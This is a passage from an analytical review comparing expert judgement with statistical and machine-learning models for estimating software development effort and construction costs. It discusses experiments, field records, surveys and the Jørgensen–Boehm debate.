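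Walkerden and Jeffery tested the choice of past cases more directly in 1999. According to Jørgensen, they had records of 19 projects and recruited 25 students as estimators. Each student received the records of 15 projects and estimated two of the remaining four. For each estimate, the student first picked the two past projects that seemed most similar. The researchers then ran several versions of two nearest-neighbour tools and a regression on the same 15 projects. They also made estimates from the projects the students had picked, using a fixed calculation to scale those projects' effort for size.

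| Method | MAPE |
|---|---|
| Students' choice of projects, scaled by size | 39% |
| Most accurate model | 46% |
| Students' own estimates | 56% |
| Six other versions of the models | 55% to 114% |

The students picked better projects than the tools did, but lost much of that advantage when they used those projects to produce an estimate. Some made plain mistakes, such as reasoning that if a project took 250 hours with a team of two, each person must have needed 500. This result fits Dawes's view that experts are better at choosing facts than at combining them.

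A firm can copy this division of labour cheaply by asking its estimator to name the most similar past jobs and doing the scaling in a spreadsheet. Under the last-step rule, this counts as a model's estimate, so the experiment is not evidence that people should produce the final figure.

The students were not experts either, so they had no years of estimating practice to help them choose. They may have paid more attention to features that obviously matter, whereas a tool with equal weights gives a trivial feature as much influence as an important one. The seven-point lead over the best model is also small for a test with 50 estimates of only 19 projects.

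The students' own estimates were more accurate than the regression, which most often had the largest error of all the methods. This is not surprising, because the regression was fitted to only 15 past projects.

### Practitioners against calibrated models

Myrtveit and Stensrud (1999), in *A controlled experiment to assess the benefits of estimating with analogy*, had more projects and more experienced people. They used data from 48 projects involving packaged business software, and 68 practitioners took part. Each practitioner estimated one randomly assigned project, using a set of numbers describing it and the records of the other 47. The researchers fitted a regression and ran ANGEL on the same 47 records.

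Jørgensen reports average errors of 127% for the regression, 154% for the nearest neighbours and 243% for the practitioners. All three are worse than the 100% error that would result from estimating zero for every project. Unlike Function Points and COCOMO, the models here had the advantage of being built from data on the same kind of projects as those they had to estimate.

Senior practitioners had an average error of 94%, and juniors 321%. Research on clinicians found only a slight benefit from experience, so a gap this large is surprising, though MAPE may exaggerate it. If the two groups included all the practitioners, the averages imply about 23 seniors and 45 juniors. A single junior who estimated ten times the actual effort would then have added about 20 percentage points to the junior average.

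The regression's average error of 127% includes the projects that the juniors estimated, so it is not directly comparable with the seniors' 94%. According to Jørgensen, the seniors were more accurate than the nearest-neighbour model but not more accurate than the regression. The nearest-neighbour model's largest error was also bigger than any of the seniors' errors.

The seniors had no information about the projects that the model lacked, and they were no more accurate than a regression calibrated to 47 similar projects. Even the seniors may have had little relevant practice, because only ten of the 68 participants had estimated projects of this type, although 61 had estimated projects of some kind.

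After their unaided estimate, the practitioners saw the output of the nearest-neighbour model and estimated the project again, and then did the same with the regression:

| Model | Model alone | Practitioners after seeing its output |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 154% | 126% |
| Regression | 127% | 136% |

With either model, the practitioners' average error fell by almost half, yet on average they believed that the models had not helped. Each practitioner estimated only one project, so they had little chance to learn otherwise. Some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the same project a second and third time, because the unaided estimate always came first.

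It is less clear whether the practitioners improved on the models. They made the nearest-neighbour estimates considerably more accurate but the regression estimates slightly less accurate. This may be because nearest-neighbour estimates are sometimes absurd in ways a person can recognise, such as when the chosen neighbour is an outlier, and regression makes fewer such mistakes.

Myrtveit and Stensrud tried to replicate earlier work in which nearest neighbours beat regression, but got different results. They attribute this to differences in the datasets, the rules for removing outliers, the error measures and the expertise of the people involved. They conclude that neither their results nor the earlier ones are robust enough to be generally valid.

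### Lists of attributes and finished sizes

To keep private information out of the comparison, researchers have limited experts to the data the model can use. A project manager normally reads a description of what the customer wants and asks questions about it, but the participants in these experiments had a table of numbers instead. Jørgensen, in *A Review of Studies on Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort*, suggests that calibrated models did at least as well as people in such experiments partly because of this restriction and partly because several of the experiments used students. Poor estimates made from a table therefore don't prove that practitioners would reason badly about a job described in the usual way.

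Jørgensen also found that the experts' average error was 157% in the four experiments with equal data and 36% in eight studies where the experts had additional information. This suggests that context is very valuable, but the studies differed in other ways too. Most of the eight took their expert estimates from real projects, where a team can adjust its work to fit the estimate. Excluding Manager E would also lower the 157% to about 106%, which is still about three times the error of the better-informed experts.

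The 1991 managers and the formulas they were compared with both used the project's finished size, which nobody knows before a project starts. Kemerer warned that his line counts were likely to be much more accurate than any count made in advance. Function counts are available earlier, but they vary with the person who makes them. Schofield cites studies in which different people's counts for the same system varied by about 12% in one case and up to 30% in another. In COCOMO, a size estimate that is 30% too high raises the effort estimate by 32%. An expert who recalls a similar project might depend less on the exact count, though none of these experiments tested that.

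A 1990 experiment by Kusters and colleagues shows that both experts and models can be far off when a project's final size is unknown. Fourteen project leaders read a three-page specification with 14 diagrams and estimated the effort for one completed project. They then estimated it again with two commercial tools, judging the inputs themselves. The project had taken eight person-months, but the leaders' own estimates averaged 28.4 and those from the tools averaged 27.7 and 48.5. According to Jørgensen, the estimates from the tools varied almost as much from one leader to another as the unaided estimates did. A formula loses much of its consistency when each user has to judge the size separately.

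All of these experiments used few projects. Manager A's and Estor's good results both come from fifteen systems at one firm, and Walkerden and Jeffery had 19 projects. If two estimators were equally good, one of them would still come closer on every one of five new projects by chance in about one test in 16. Vicinanza and colleagues cautioned that their own test suggested the approach was plausible but did not prove that it would work elsewhere.

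## Field records from software organisations and the pooled comparisons

Unlike most participants in those experiments, an estimator at work has usually read the specification, spoken to the customer and found out who will write the code. Company records can show whether this extra knowledge makes the estimator more accurate than a model. The records are harder to interpret than experiments because companies don't assign jobs to estimating methods at random.

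### Company records

Atkinson and Shepperd (1994), Jørgensen (1997), Niessink and van Vliet (1997) and Grimstad and Jørgensen (2007) all compared expert estimates with models on real software work. So did Kitchenham, Lawrence Pfleeger and colleagues (2002), in *An empirical study of maintenance and development estimation accuracy*. Jørgensen's 2007 review gives these average percentage errors (MAPE):

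| Study | Jobs | Experts | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atkinson and Shepperd | 21 | 39% | Nearest neighbours 8%, 50% and 68%; Function Points 99% |
| Jørgensen (1997) | 26 | 20% | Function Points 10% |
| Niessink and van Vliet | 140 | 57% | Best nearest neighbours 40%; best Function Points 71% |
| Kitchenham and colleagues | 145 | 25% | Regression on function points 44% |
| Grimstad and Jørgensen | 18 | 18% | Simple rules 7% |

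The outsourcing company that Kitchenham and colleagues studied was the only one where the experts were more accurate than every model. This is the best field evidence for experts, because one of those models was a regression that the researchers had fitted to the company's own jobs. But the company followed a careful estimating process. For each job, the project manager and an independent estimator chose among eight methods, and they usually used three for larger jobs. Other staff reviewed the result, and the company recorded how the estimators had reached it. Estimates that averaged several methods had an error of 27%, almost the same as those from expert judgement alone. Jørgensen adds that the company may have used judgement alone for its simplest jobs, which would make the experts look more accurate than they were.

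Niessink and van Vliet studied 18 months of changes to one large system. Their function-point model estimated effort mainly from the size of a change, but in these records the size of the component being changed mattered much more. A programmer altering three lines must first understand the code around them. The model therefore did worse than the experts partly because it relied on the wrong measure of size, which a firm could correct by recording component size for every job. Nearest neighbours did better than both the model and the experts, but that result is for the most accurate of several versions the tool tried.

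Atkinson and Shepperd's 8% is also less impressive than it looks. They tried three nearest-neighbour models, and a firm would have had to know in advance which one to use. All three models used the software's finished size, which nobody knew when the company's experts made their estimates.

### A model that estimators adjusted

In Jørgensen's 1997 study of a large telecom company, only five of the 26 projects used the Function Points model. The model's average error was half that of the experts, and every error above 30% came from an expert estimate. But when Jørgensen applied the model exactly as the textbook prescribes, its error was 58%. According to Jørgensen's 2004 review, most of the projects that used the model also had an expert estimate, built up from individual activities, and combined the two.

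Jørgensen and Gruschke, in *Industrial Use of Formal Software Cost Estimation Models*, show what such adjustment can look like. They describe five projects at a large Norwegian software organisation, probably the same five. The official procedure was to count function points, adjust the count, and divide it by the average output of past projects, which was 0.15 points per hour for COBOL and 0.35 for a newer tool named PowerBuilder. The researchers followed this procedure and compared the results, in hours, with the estimates that the projects had used:

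| Project | Official procedure | Estimate used | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,112 | 993 | 1,082 |
| 2 | 1,392 | 1,643 | 1,696 |
| 3 | 1,279 | 732 | 841 |
| 4 | 2,720 | 1,970 | 2,531 |
| 5 | 5,898 | 6,240 | 6,048 |

The estimates actually used were off by 10% on average, and those from the official procedure by 35%. They differed mainly in the assumed productivity. On the third project, the estimator raised it from 0.15 to 0.26 points per hour, which cut the estimate by over 40%. The estimator may have known that this team was unusually fast, or may have wanted the total to match a figure already in mind, but nobody recorded the reason.

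Jørgensen and Gruschke call this expert estimation in disguise. Under the last-step rule, an estimate is closer to an expert's than to a model's if its decisive rate comes from someone's judgement. If these are the projects from the 1997 study, the result that seems to favour a model there largely favours experts who had a model's structure to work with. The comparison may still understate the official procedure's accuracy, because the first project's team was working to an estimate of 993 hours and might well have used more than 1,082 hours if its budget had been 2,112.

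### Why field comparisons are biased

In Grimstad and Jørgensen's records, estimators rarely used the model early in a project and never used it for unfamiliar kinds of project. Experts therefore had to estimate the hardest jobs, while the model was used on easier ones. When the researchers kept only the projects where the estimator had some relevant experience, the experts' average error fell from 18% to 10%, while the model's stayed at 7%. This is very little evidence, because it comes from at most 18 projects. Jørgensen reports that none of the other field studies in his review adjusted for experience in this way, and suspects that they understate how well experts do.

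Experts have another disadvantage when researchers run the model on completed jobs. Besides using the finished size, as in Atkinson and Shepperd's test, the model can be fitted to data from later jobs. If a researcher leaves out one job at a time and fits the model to the rest, the estimate for the first job in the records depends on jobs that came years later, while the expert could only have learned from earlier ones.

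Field comparisons can favour the experts because a team can make its work fit an estimate it knows about, but not one that a researcher calculates later. Kitchenham and colleagues concluded that this had not happened at the outsourcing company they studied, which makes their result more convincing.

Competitive bidding distorts the records too. Suppose a job will take 1,000 hours, and five firms estimate 800, 900, 1,000, 1,100 and 1,200. Their average is right, but if the customer takes the lowest price, the records contain only the 800-hour estimate and show an overrun of 25%. Such records would make experts look optimistic even if estimators as a group were not. A model that a researcher later runs on all completed jobs is not subject to this selection.

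These biases work in different directions, and hardly any of the studies measured their size. A ten-point gap between experts and models in a field study could easily come from how the jobs were chosen.

### Questionnaire surveys

Three surveys asked organisations or professionals how they estimated and how far their projects had overrun. The largest, by Heemstra and Kusters (1991), covered 597 Dutch companies. This is the share of projects that overran by less than 10%:

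| Project size | Companies using Function Points | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 66.7% | 79.5% |
| Medium | 43.5% | 51.4% |
| Large | 27.7% | 50.0% |
| Very large | 33.3% | 47.6% |

The companies that relied on judgement did better at every size. But none of the 21 very large projects at companies with models took more than twice the estimated effort, compared with 9.5% of those at the companies that relied on judgement. Avoiding a few such overruns could be worth more to a company than many small improvements. The difference may be due to chance, though. If the true risk were 9.5% at both kinds of company, 21 projects would still include no such overrun about 12% of the time.

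The other surveys have conflicting results. Bergeron and St-Arnaud (1992) asked 89 professionals about their latest sizeable project. By the planning phase, errors tended to be smaller where estimators relied more on expert judgement (a correlation of 0.46) and larger where they relied more on models (0.27). Lederer and Prasad (2000) surveyed 112 organisations and found that those relying more on intuition and memory had slightly more projects with overruns. That correlation was only 0.19, which accounts for less than 4% of the variation, and using models made no significant difference.

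None of the surveys can show that the estimating method caused the difference. A company might adopt a model because it has difficult projects or a history of overruns.

### Optimism and accountability

Software estimates are too low more often than too high. Moløkken and Jørgensen, in *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*, found that 60–80% of projects overran their effort or schedule, with average overruns of 30–40%. Pluutus (2026), in *Monitoring Effort Overruns in Software Maintenance*, reports on a five-year maintenance project at Netcompany. Of 1,623 completed changes, 53.4% took longer than the first estimate and 31.4% took less time. The team often raised an estimate during the work, but 46.8% of the revisions came only after the estimated hours had run out. Pluutus did not test an effort model on the same changes, so we can't tell from these figures whether a model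 would have been more accurate.

Estimates are inaccurate partly because of the situation in which people make them. In a later article for practitioners, InfoQ's *What We Do and Don't Know about Software Development Effort Estimation*, Jørgensen writes that underestimation is common when firms compete on price. In-house projects show no such tendency and are sometimes overestimated. Estimators who hear the customer's budget or expectations also tend to stay too close to them without noticing. Even describing a project as "small and simple" can lower the estimate, and researchers have found no reliable way to undo the effect afterwards.

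More information can therefore make an estimator less accurate. An estimator may learn that the customer's data are disorganised in the same meeting where the customer mentions a budget. The budget can't affect a model that receives only the size of the job, unless the person who judges the size knows the budget.

Optimism also comes from planning one's own work. Jørgensen's 2004 review cites psychological research in which people were more realistic about other people's tasks than about their own. They worked out how to do their own tasks, but were more likely to ask how long similar jobs had taken when the task was someone else's. Jørgensen had found no test of this in software. If it holds there, a firm should be careful about letting the programmer who will do a job estimate it alone, although that person may know the most about it.

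Holding estimators responsible for their accuracy was the only practice associated with fewer overruns in Lederer and Prasad's survey. Two software studies also found that estimates were more accurate when managers made accuracy an important measure of performance. In general research on judgement, however, strong pressure to be accurate tends to make difficult judgements worse, because people fall back on instinct. Jørgensen thinks both findings can be true. Moderate accountability may make estimators collect more information and criticise their own reasoning, and it also gives teams a reason to make the work fit the estimate.

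Fitting the work to the estimate can be expensive. Jørgensen's *A Critique of How We Measure and Interpret the Accuracy of Software* describes a company that rewarded the project leaders with the most accurate estimates. Estimates rose and productivity fell because leaders learned to ask for plenty of time and spend whatever was left polishing the product. Adding 30% to every estimate can fail in a similar way, since project leaders who know about the addition may take 30% off first or use the extra hours to build a larger product. To know whether its estimators are improving, a firm has to track what its projects cost and delivered as well as the estimation error.

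### Ten studies out of sixteen

Jørgensen's 2007 review pools these field studies with the experiments. It includes every published comparison of expert and model estimates of software effort he could find that explained how the estimates were made. The experts' average accuracy was higher in ten of the studies, and the models' was higher in six.

If experts and models were equally accurate and each study were like a coin toss, experts would win at least ten of the sixteen studies about 23% of the time. The count therefore gives little reason to think that experts are generally better, though it is a reason to doubt that models have the kind of advantage they have in clinical prediction, where experts clearly won only 8 of 136 studies.

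The experts' lead also depends on the type of study:

| Type of study | Experts ahead | Models ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory experiments | 4 | 1 |
| Field estimates compared with models run by researchers | 3 | 2 |
| Both kinds of estimate from the field | 3 | 3 |

The last row covers the three surveys, two of the company studies and a study of student projects. Jørgensen found no large differences in any of the six. In the student study, seven teams estimated a project that other teams had carried out the year before. Their average error was 15.8%, compared with 19.2% for repeating the previous year's figure. A firm will rarely have such a close match in its records, and since the students had seen the earlier figure, they may only have adjusted it.

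Comparing experts with the average model favours the experts when a study includes a bad model. Jørgensen also compared the average expert with the best model in each study that allowed it, and the model was more accurate in seven of the eight. A firm that could tell in advance which model was best would therefore do well to use it, but picking the best model after the results are known overstates how accurate models are, and the same bias arises when the best expert is picked that way.

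One of the experts' ten wins is doubtful even by Jørgensen's own rule. For Niessink and van Vliet's study, he gives errors of 40% and 71% for the best version of each model, which average slightly less than the experts' 57%. The experts have the lower error only if the average includes the less accurate versions of the models.

Counting studies ignores their size, so Jørgensen also calculated an average weighted by each study's number of estimates. Across the twelve studies that reported mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), the weighted average was 99% for experts and 107% for models. Without the experiment on five managers, both averages were 78%.

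### Why an earlier count was tied

In his 2004 review, Jørgensen had counted five studies in favour of experts, five in favour of models and five that showed no difference. Shepperd and MacDonell were still citing that result in 2012 as an example of an inconclusive review. Comparing the two lists shows how it turned into ten against six:

| Change | Experts ahead | No difference | Models ahead |
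|---|---|---|---|
| Count in 2004 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Remove three studies | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Give every tie to one side | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| Move two studies from models to experts | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| Add four studies | 10 | 0 | 6 |

Two of the three studies he removed were not about effort estimates, and the third did not fully explain how the estimates were made. Two other studies, Atkinson and Shepperd's and Niessink and van Vliet's, changed from wins for models to wins for experts because the review now compared the experts with the average model instead of the best one. Experts were more accurate in one of the four studies he added, and models were more accurate in the other three.

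The experts' lead therefore came entirely from reclassifying twelve studies that were already in the earlier review, where they had been split four, four and four. Neither way of counting is wrong. Assigning each tie to one side may use more of the evidence, but it turns small differences into wins. For example, Lederer and Prasad's survey became a win for models although using models had no significant effect in it.

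### Calibration and the date of the study

In the 2004 review, every experiment with uncalibrated models favoured the experts, and in every experiment with calibrated ones the models did at least as well. The 2007 review found a weaker pattern. These are the results according to its descriptions of the individual studies, some of which tested models at more than one level of calibration:

| Calibration of the model | Experts ahead | Mixed | Models ahead |
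|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Medium | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| High | 2 | 3 | 3 |

(Jørgensen's own summary has a fourth win for models at high calibration, from Grimstad and Jørgensen's study, which he elsewhere describes as medium.)

A model with low calibration beat the experts in only one study, which covered ten projects. The model's error was 23% and the experts' was 34%. One of the researchers told Jørgensen that the model's makers had probably built it from similar projects, so it may have suited the new ones by accident, which would fit the general pattern.

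Calibration may also explain a change over time. Experts were more accurate in nine of the first eleven studies but only one of the last five. This split was chosen after seeing the results, which exaggerates the contrast, and Jørgensen thought it too early to call the change a trend. But he noticed that later researchers had tested more models fitted to local data. If that explains the change, the experts' early success is weak evidence of how an estimator would compare with a model built from the firm's own records.

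### Whether the pooled studies show the value of context

Jørgensen's other main condition for experts to outperform models is that they know relevant context missing from the models. An experienced project leader may know, for example, that one programmer has already solved a very similar problem, or that another always adds refinements nobody asked for. A model's inputs are unlikely to include either fact.

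The number of studies in which experts were more accurate does not support the idea that they do better when they have more information than the model. Experts were more accurate in three of the four studies where both sides had the same data, and in seven of the twelve where the experts had more. Jørgensen relies instead on the experts' average errors, which were 157% with the same data and 36% with extra information. Leaving out the manager from military software narrows that gap but does not close it.

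A better check is to compare the models' errors in the two groups. The models never had the extra information, so if that information explains the contrast, their errors should be about the same in both. The following averages use Jørgensen's figures for each study, except for one of the eight studies with extra information, for which he gives no percentages. Leaving it out lowers the experts' average from 36% to 30%.

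| | Experts | Average model | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same data (4 studies) | 157% | 226% | 83% |
| Experts had more (7 studies) | 30% | 31% | 22% |

The models' errors fell about as sharply as the experts', so most of the contrast must come from something other than context. The jobs may have been easier to estimate, and more of the models were calibrated. If the manager from military software is excluded, the experts' error was about 1.3 times the best model's in the experiments and 1.4 times in the other studies, so extra information did not visibly improve the experts' accuracy relative to the best model.

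The contrast between 157% and 36% is not good evidence that context makes experts more accurate. Context may still help, since optimism in real projects may have cancelled some of its benefit, and some of the models had advantages of their own, such as having the finished size as an input. Testing this would require giving estimators the extra information on some jobs and withholding it on others of the same kind.

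### Jørgensen and Boehm's exchange

In *Software Development Effort Estimation* (2009), Jørgensen and Boehm debated what firms and researchers should do given this evidence. Boehm had created COCOMO, the formula that overestimated badly in the 1991 experiment. Both men favoured combining methods but took opposite sides for the debate.

Jørgensen argued that models had been researched long enough to be assessed on their results. After 40 years and over a thousand studies and reports, few firms used models, and experts had still been more accurate in ten of sixteen comparisons. Only 15% of journal papers on software estimation dealt with judgement, so he thought it had more room for improvement than models did, for example through checklists and structured group discussions.

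Boehm replied that ten out of sixteen was not conclusive, and that a profession that relies on judgement had a discouraging record. He cited an analysis in which only four of 50 projects had come within 10% of their estimates, and surveys by the Standish Group, a consultancy, in which about 30% of projects met theirs. The Standish figures are doubtful, since Moløkken and Jørgensen found that the group's surveys reported much larger overruns than others did. Jørgensen agreed that experts were not very accurate, but he was surprised that the models had not done better.

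One reason, according to Boehm, was that testers often misused the models. Organisations differ in what they count as a line of code or an hour of work, and he and his colleagues had found differences of a factor of three between one evaluation's data and COCOMO's definitions. Some evaluations had also tested only the basic version of COCOMO, which uses little more than software size. On the 63 projects in COCOMO's database, the basic version came within a factor of 1.3 of actual effort 29% of the time, while the version with 15 further productivity factors did so 78% of the time.

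The 78% comes from the projects used to build the model, so it may not hold for new ones. In Kemerer's test on other projects, the further factors added almost nothing. Jørgensen replied that advanced models are rarely much more accurate than simple ones, because they fit old data too closely. He also cited an analysis of 12 datasets in which the relation between size and effort varied widely. If a model's counting rules need such careful handling, a firm might do better to spend the money on training its estimators.

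Calibration can make a large difference to COCOMO, though. Hira (2020), in *Calibrating COCOMO® II for functional size metrics*, a dissertation that Boehm supervised, adapted a later version of the model to function points, using 50 data points from two organisations. The calibrated model's estimates were within 25% of the actual effort 68% of the time, compared with 36% for the best alternative. The alternatives were other formulas, so the result does not show how the model would compare with an expert.

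Jørgensen and Boehm also disagreed about whether models can account for rare, specific facts. Jørgensen's example was a serious conflict between a project leader and his best programmer, which no model he knew of included. Boehm answered that COCOMO has ratings for a team's capability, including how well its members cooperate. But someone still has to judge how much the conflict will lower the rating, which, as Jørgensen said, brings back the weaknesses of expert judgement. Boehm accepted that models lack the data to estimate the effect of exceptionally good teams.

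Boehm's most practical argument was that a manager can pressure an estimator into a lower figure, but to lower a model's figure someone has to change its inputs, and the change is on record. Jørgensen replied that the inputs are judgements too, and just as open to pressure. The five Norwegian projects support both arguments. The estimator on the third project changed the hourly rate, apparently without anyone objecting, but because the official rate was written down, the researchers could later see how much it had changed.

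Boehm also reported a survey of 16 managers who buy software and 28 professional cost estimators. On a scale where 3 meant that models and human judgement were equally valuable, the two groups gave models 4.3 and 4.4 for preparing cost proposals. For decisions about whether to make, buy or outsource software, the scores were 2.35 and 2.7, in favour of judgement. These scores are opinions, and practitioners can misjudge usefulness. In Myrtveit and Stensrud's experiment, practitioners did not notice most of the benefit they got from seeing a model's output.

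In his closing statement, Boehm advised firms to keep every estimate, compare it with the result, and use the difference to recalibrate both models and people. Since no method would ever be perfect, he also recommended designing software so that a team can drop the least important features when it falls behind. Jørgensen readily agreed, but did not think this counted against his main claim that improving judgement should come first. In a later article for practitioners, he still described models as less accurate than experts on average, but advised firms to build simple models from their own data and use them together with expert estimates.

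## Construction and manufacturing costs

Builders have estimated costs for much longer than software firms have, and construction has a profession, quantity surveying, that specialises in it. Once the drawings are finished, an estimator can list the quantities of concrete, pipe and excavation, price each one and add them up. Somebody usually has to judge the prices and many of the quantities, so even this estimate is largely expert judgement. *The Role of Neural Networks in Early Stage Cost Estimation*, by Lowe, Hickson and colleagues, describes estimates made before that stage as resting mostly on simple models and professional judgement. If experts have had mixed results in software because the trade is young, they should do better in construction.

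### Low estimates with less scatter

Construction estimates are also too low, but the error is more consistent. *Estimation accuracy in the (building|road) construction industry*, an online analysis, compares planned and actual durations for 101 projects, mostly buildings, and 746 road projects. The mostly building projects took about 9% longer than planned, and the road projects about 24% longer. Only 1.5% of the road projects took less time than planned. Contractors had bid for this work, which encourages low estimates. The building estimates were much less scattered than estimates for small software tasks, and in both groups the shortfall was about the same percentage for small and large projects. A firm can correct such a consistent error by multiplying every estimate by the same number.

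Estimators do not necessarily learn from their mistakes, even though estimating is an established trade. Limburg (2025), in *Prioritizing Learning*, studied 18 completed road projects at a large Dutch contractor and interviewed 23 of its employees. Staff costs differed from the estimate by 45% on average. The employees thought reviewing past projects was worthwhile, but they had little time for it, tried to avoid blame and often kept information within their own part of the firm. The firm therefore did not meet Kahneman and Klein's condition of prompt and clear feedback, although it had the figures to provide such feedback.

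### New York's construction schedules

*A Comparative Evaluation of CatBoost Decision Trees and Expert Intuition* (Lauble, Steuer and Haghsheno, 2023) compared a model with human estimates of duration, not cost, for 367 public projects in New York City, including streets, schools and parks.

The researchers took the first schedule in the city's records for each project and assumed that a person had drawn it up. They did not recruit any experts. The records have no information on who that person was, what documents they had or whether anyone had pressed them for an early date.

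The model, CatBoost, builds small decision trees one after another, and each new tree corrects some of the error left by the earlier ones. The researchers fitted it to 80% of the projects and kept 20% for testing. They always gave it basic facts such as the type of project, its location and the client agency. In some versions they added the total changes to the budget and schedule since the project began, or 65 economic and political figures for the year in which design started. These are the errors in days:

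| | Average | Median | Exceeded by a quarter of projects | Largest | Projects on which CatBoost was closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City's first schedule | 528 | 365 | 833 | 4,528 | |
| CatBoost, basic facts | 486 | 357 | 595 | 3,625 | 45% |
| CatBoost, with economic data | 253 | 184 | 319 | 3,182 | 40% |
| CatBoost, with project changes | 290 | 191 | 336 | 3,976 | 57% |
| CatBoost, with both | 212 | 157 | 263 | 3,986 | 59% |

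The final duration is the first schedule plus the changes, so a model that is given the schedule changes has almost all the information it needs to calculate it. The versions that include project changes therefore don't test forecasting at the start of a project. Given the basic facts alone, CatBoost had an average error only 8% lower than the experts', and the experts were closer on 55% of the projects.

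The experts were more accurate than the model on the typical project, but their average error was higher because their worst estimates were further off. A quarter of their schedules were wrong by more than two years, and the worst was wrong by more than 12. The model's lead grows from 8% to 18% when accuracy is measured by root mean squared error, which gives large errors more weight. The experts did worse than the model on the rare disasters, which estimators are supposed to foresee better than a formula can.

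Most of the experts' error came from underestimating durations. The first schedules averaged 2,291 days, while the final durations averaged 2,723. A city could have removed this bias without machine learning by adding 19% to every schedule.

Other features of the study make it hard to say whether the experts or CatBoost forecast more accurately. Even when CatBoost used only the basic facts, these included some later information, because the researchers took them from each project's last record, including the phase it had reached. At least a quarter of the experts' schedules had an error of zero days, which is hard to believe for projects that lasted more than seven years on average. The city's dataset contains expected completion dates as well as actual ones, so some of these projects may not have finished, and an expected date that nobody had revised would count as a perfect forecast.

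The percentages in the last column also correspond to whole numbers of projects out of 367, not out of the 20% kept for testing, so they may include many projects used to train the model. It is also unclear why the economic data should nearly halve the average error, since all projects that started in the same year have the same 65 figures and the model already included the start date. It is even stranger that CatBoost was closer on fewer projects when these data were added.

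Lauble and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which forecast would be closer. It predicted that CatBoost would be closer in unstable conditions, such as high unemployment, which they connect with Kahneman and Klein's view that experts need a regular environment. This result is tentative because there are doubts about the forecast errors themselves. The researchers recommend using CatBoost to check schedulers' figures, not to replace schedulers.

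### Early estimates for Montana's roads and bridges

Gransberg, Jeong and colleagues (2017), in *Top-down Construction Cost Estimating Model Using an Artificial Neural Network*, compared cost estimates directly. Montana's transport department prepares an early estimate for each project at its preliminary field review. The researchers set these estimates beside a regression and a neural network, a model that passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums and can fit curved relations. The models used facts available at the same stage, such as length, width and terrain, and took many of them from the department's own review reports. These are the average percentage errors (MAPE):

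| Type of work | Projects | Average cost | Engineers | Regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seal and cover (light resurfacing) | 81 | $455,000 | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Other resurfacing and minor repairs | 97 | $1,904,000 | 21% | 25% | 23% |
| Reconstruction | 89 | $6,720,000 | 33% | 22% | 22% |
| Bridge replacement | 38 | $1,071,000 | 43% | 30% | 25% |

The engineers did about as well as the models on the lightest work and slightly better on other resurfacing, but the models did clearly better on reconstruction and bridges. This might be surprising, because a complicated project gives an experienced engineer more to notice. Gransberg and colleagues think the engineers were accurate on resurfacing because so little about it is uncertain. The Montana Department of Transportation's *MT 8227 Project Summary* instead attributes the models' lack of improvement there to their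 having fewer inputs. That can't be right for other resurfacing, where the regression used 12 inputs, compared with seven for bridges.

The models' lead on bridges is probably exaggerated. The published regression results cover the same numbers of projects as the accuracy test, which suggests that the researchers tested the formulas on the same projects they had used to fit them. With 38 bridges and seven inputs, the bridge regression had about five cases per input, far fewer than the 15 or 20 that Dawes recommends. The reconstruction formula had about 15 per input, so its 11-point lead is more believable.

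The most expensive bridge in the sample also cost only $2.48 million, less than the department-wide average of $2.62 million for the most common kind of bridge replacement. The upper limits for the two kinds of resurfacing were round numbers, $1.4 million and $5 million, so the researchers may have deliberately excluded larger jobs. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about the jobs on which a mistake would cost the most.

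As in New York, the engineers' main problem may have been a consistent bias in their estimates. An earlier study had found that Montana's construction costs grew by 46% between the first programme budget and completion. A model fitted to recorded costs doesn't have that bias, so it can be more accurate even if it is no better at distinguishing expensive projects from cheap ones.

### Models compared only with other models

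Many studies of construction costs leave out human estimators. In *A Brief Review of Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Conceptual Cost Estimation*, Ottaviani, De Marco and colleagues (2024) reviewed 49 studies of early estimates and calculated how often each technique beat each of the others. Gradient boosting had an average winning rate of 82%, followed by random forests (which average many decision trees) at 77%, neural networks at 69% and nearest neighbours at 50%. The ranking doesn't include human estimators, so a firm can use it to help choose between models but not to determine whether the best of them would be more accurate than its own staff.

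A model's failure is also hard to interpret without a human estimate for comparison. In *Analogy Based Estimation in Building Services*, Rintala, Kumar and MacLeod (2001) used cost files for the mechanical services, such as heating, of 20 buildings of ten types. They estimated each building's cost from the other 19. A regression with 17 inputs had an average error of 452% and gave some buildings a negative cost. Averaging the costs of the most similar buildings, chosen by the quantities of 35 kinds of component, gave errors of 68% to 90%. With less information, regression was the more accurate method. Its error was 55% using floor area alone, compared with 76% for averages of similar buildings chosen by floor area and building type.

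Rintala and colleagues considered neither method accurate enough for industry. They didn't ask a quantity surveyor for an estimate, though, and one who knew only the floor area and type of building might also have been wrong by 55%. A larger sample doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. In a thesis on tender prices, Elhag found that neural networks and regression both had low accuracy on a mixed collection of 230 office projects.

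Direct comparisons seem to be even scarcer in manufacturing, where people often argue for models because they are fast. According to *Machine Learning-Based Manufacturing Cost Prediction from 2D Engineering Drawings via Geometric Features* (2025), a team of specialists may need several weeks to cost one drawing of a precision part, and its estimates are often inconsistent. The paper's model takes its inputs directly from the drawing file and can produce a quotation within seconds. Those inputs include the shape of the part, which a table of past jobs usually leaves out. A manufacturer that loses orders while customers wait might prefer the model even if its own estimators were somewhat more accurate.

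### What estimators know that the records leave out

A model with few inputs can miss much of what affects a project's cost. In *Risk Assessment Tool (Associated with Cost)*, Shrestha, Uddin and colleagues (2025) built a road cost model for Tennessee's transport department, using inputs such as the type of work, the length of road and the cost of land. Its average error on 59 projects was 144%. The researchers report that they could not easily obtain data on several influences on cost, including terrain, traffic, environmental restrictions and the number of local firms competing for the work. The type of foundation also greatly affects the cost of a bridge.

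Shrestha and colleagues' clearest example is a retaining wall. If no past project included one, the model cannot allow for it, while an engineer who sees the wall on a drawing can work out its area and price it. However, the researchers do not give the engineers' errors on the same 59 projects, so the size of any advantage the engineers had is unknown.

Engineers at the same department also failed to use some of what they knew. When they knew that a road would need an item such as a culvert, but not which kind, they left its cost out. This was one of the main reasons their final estimates, made at the end of design, were on average over 45% higher than their first ones. The department later started including the cost of the most likely kind, a simple rule that makes better use of the engineers' knowledge.

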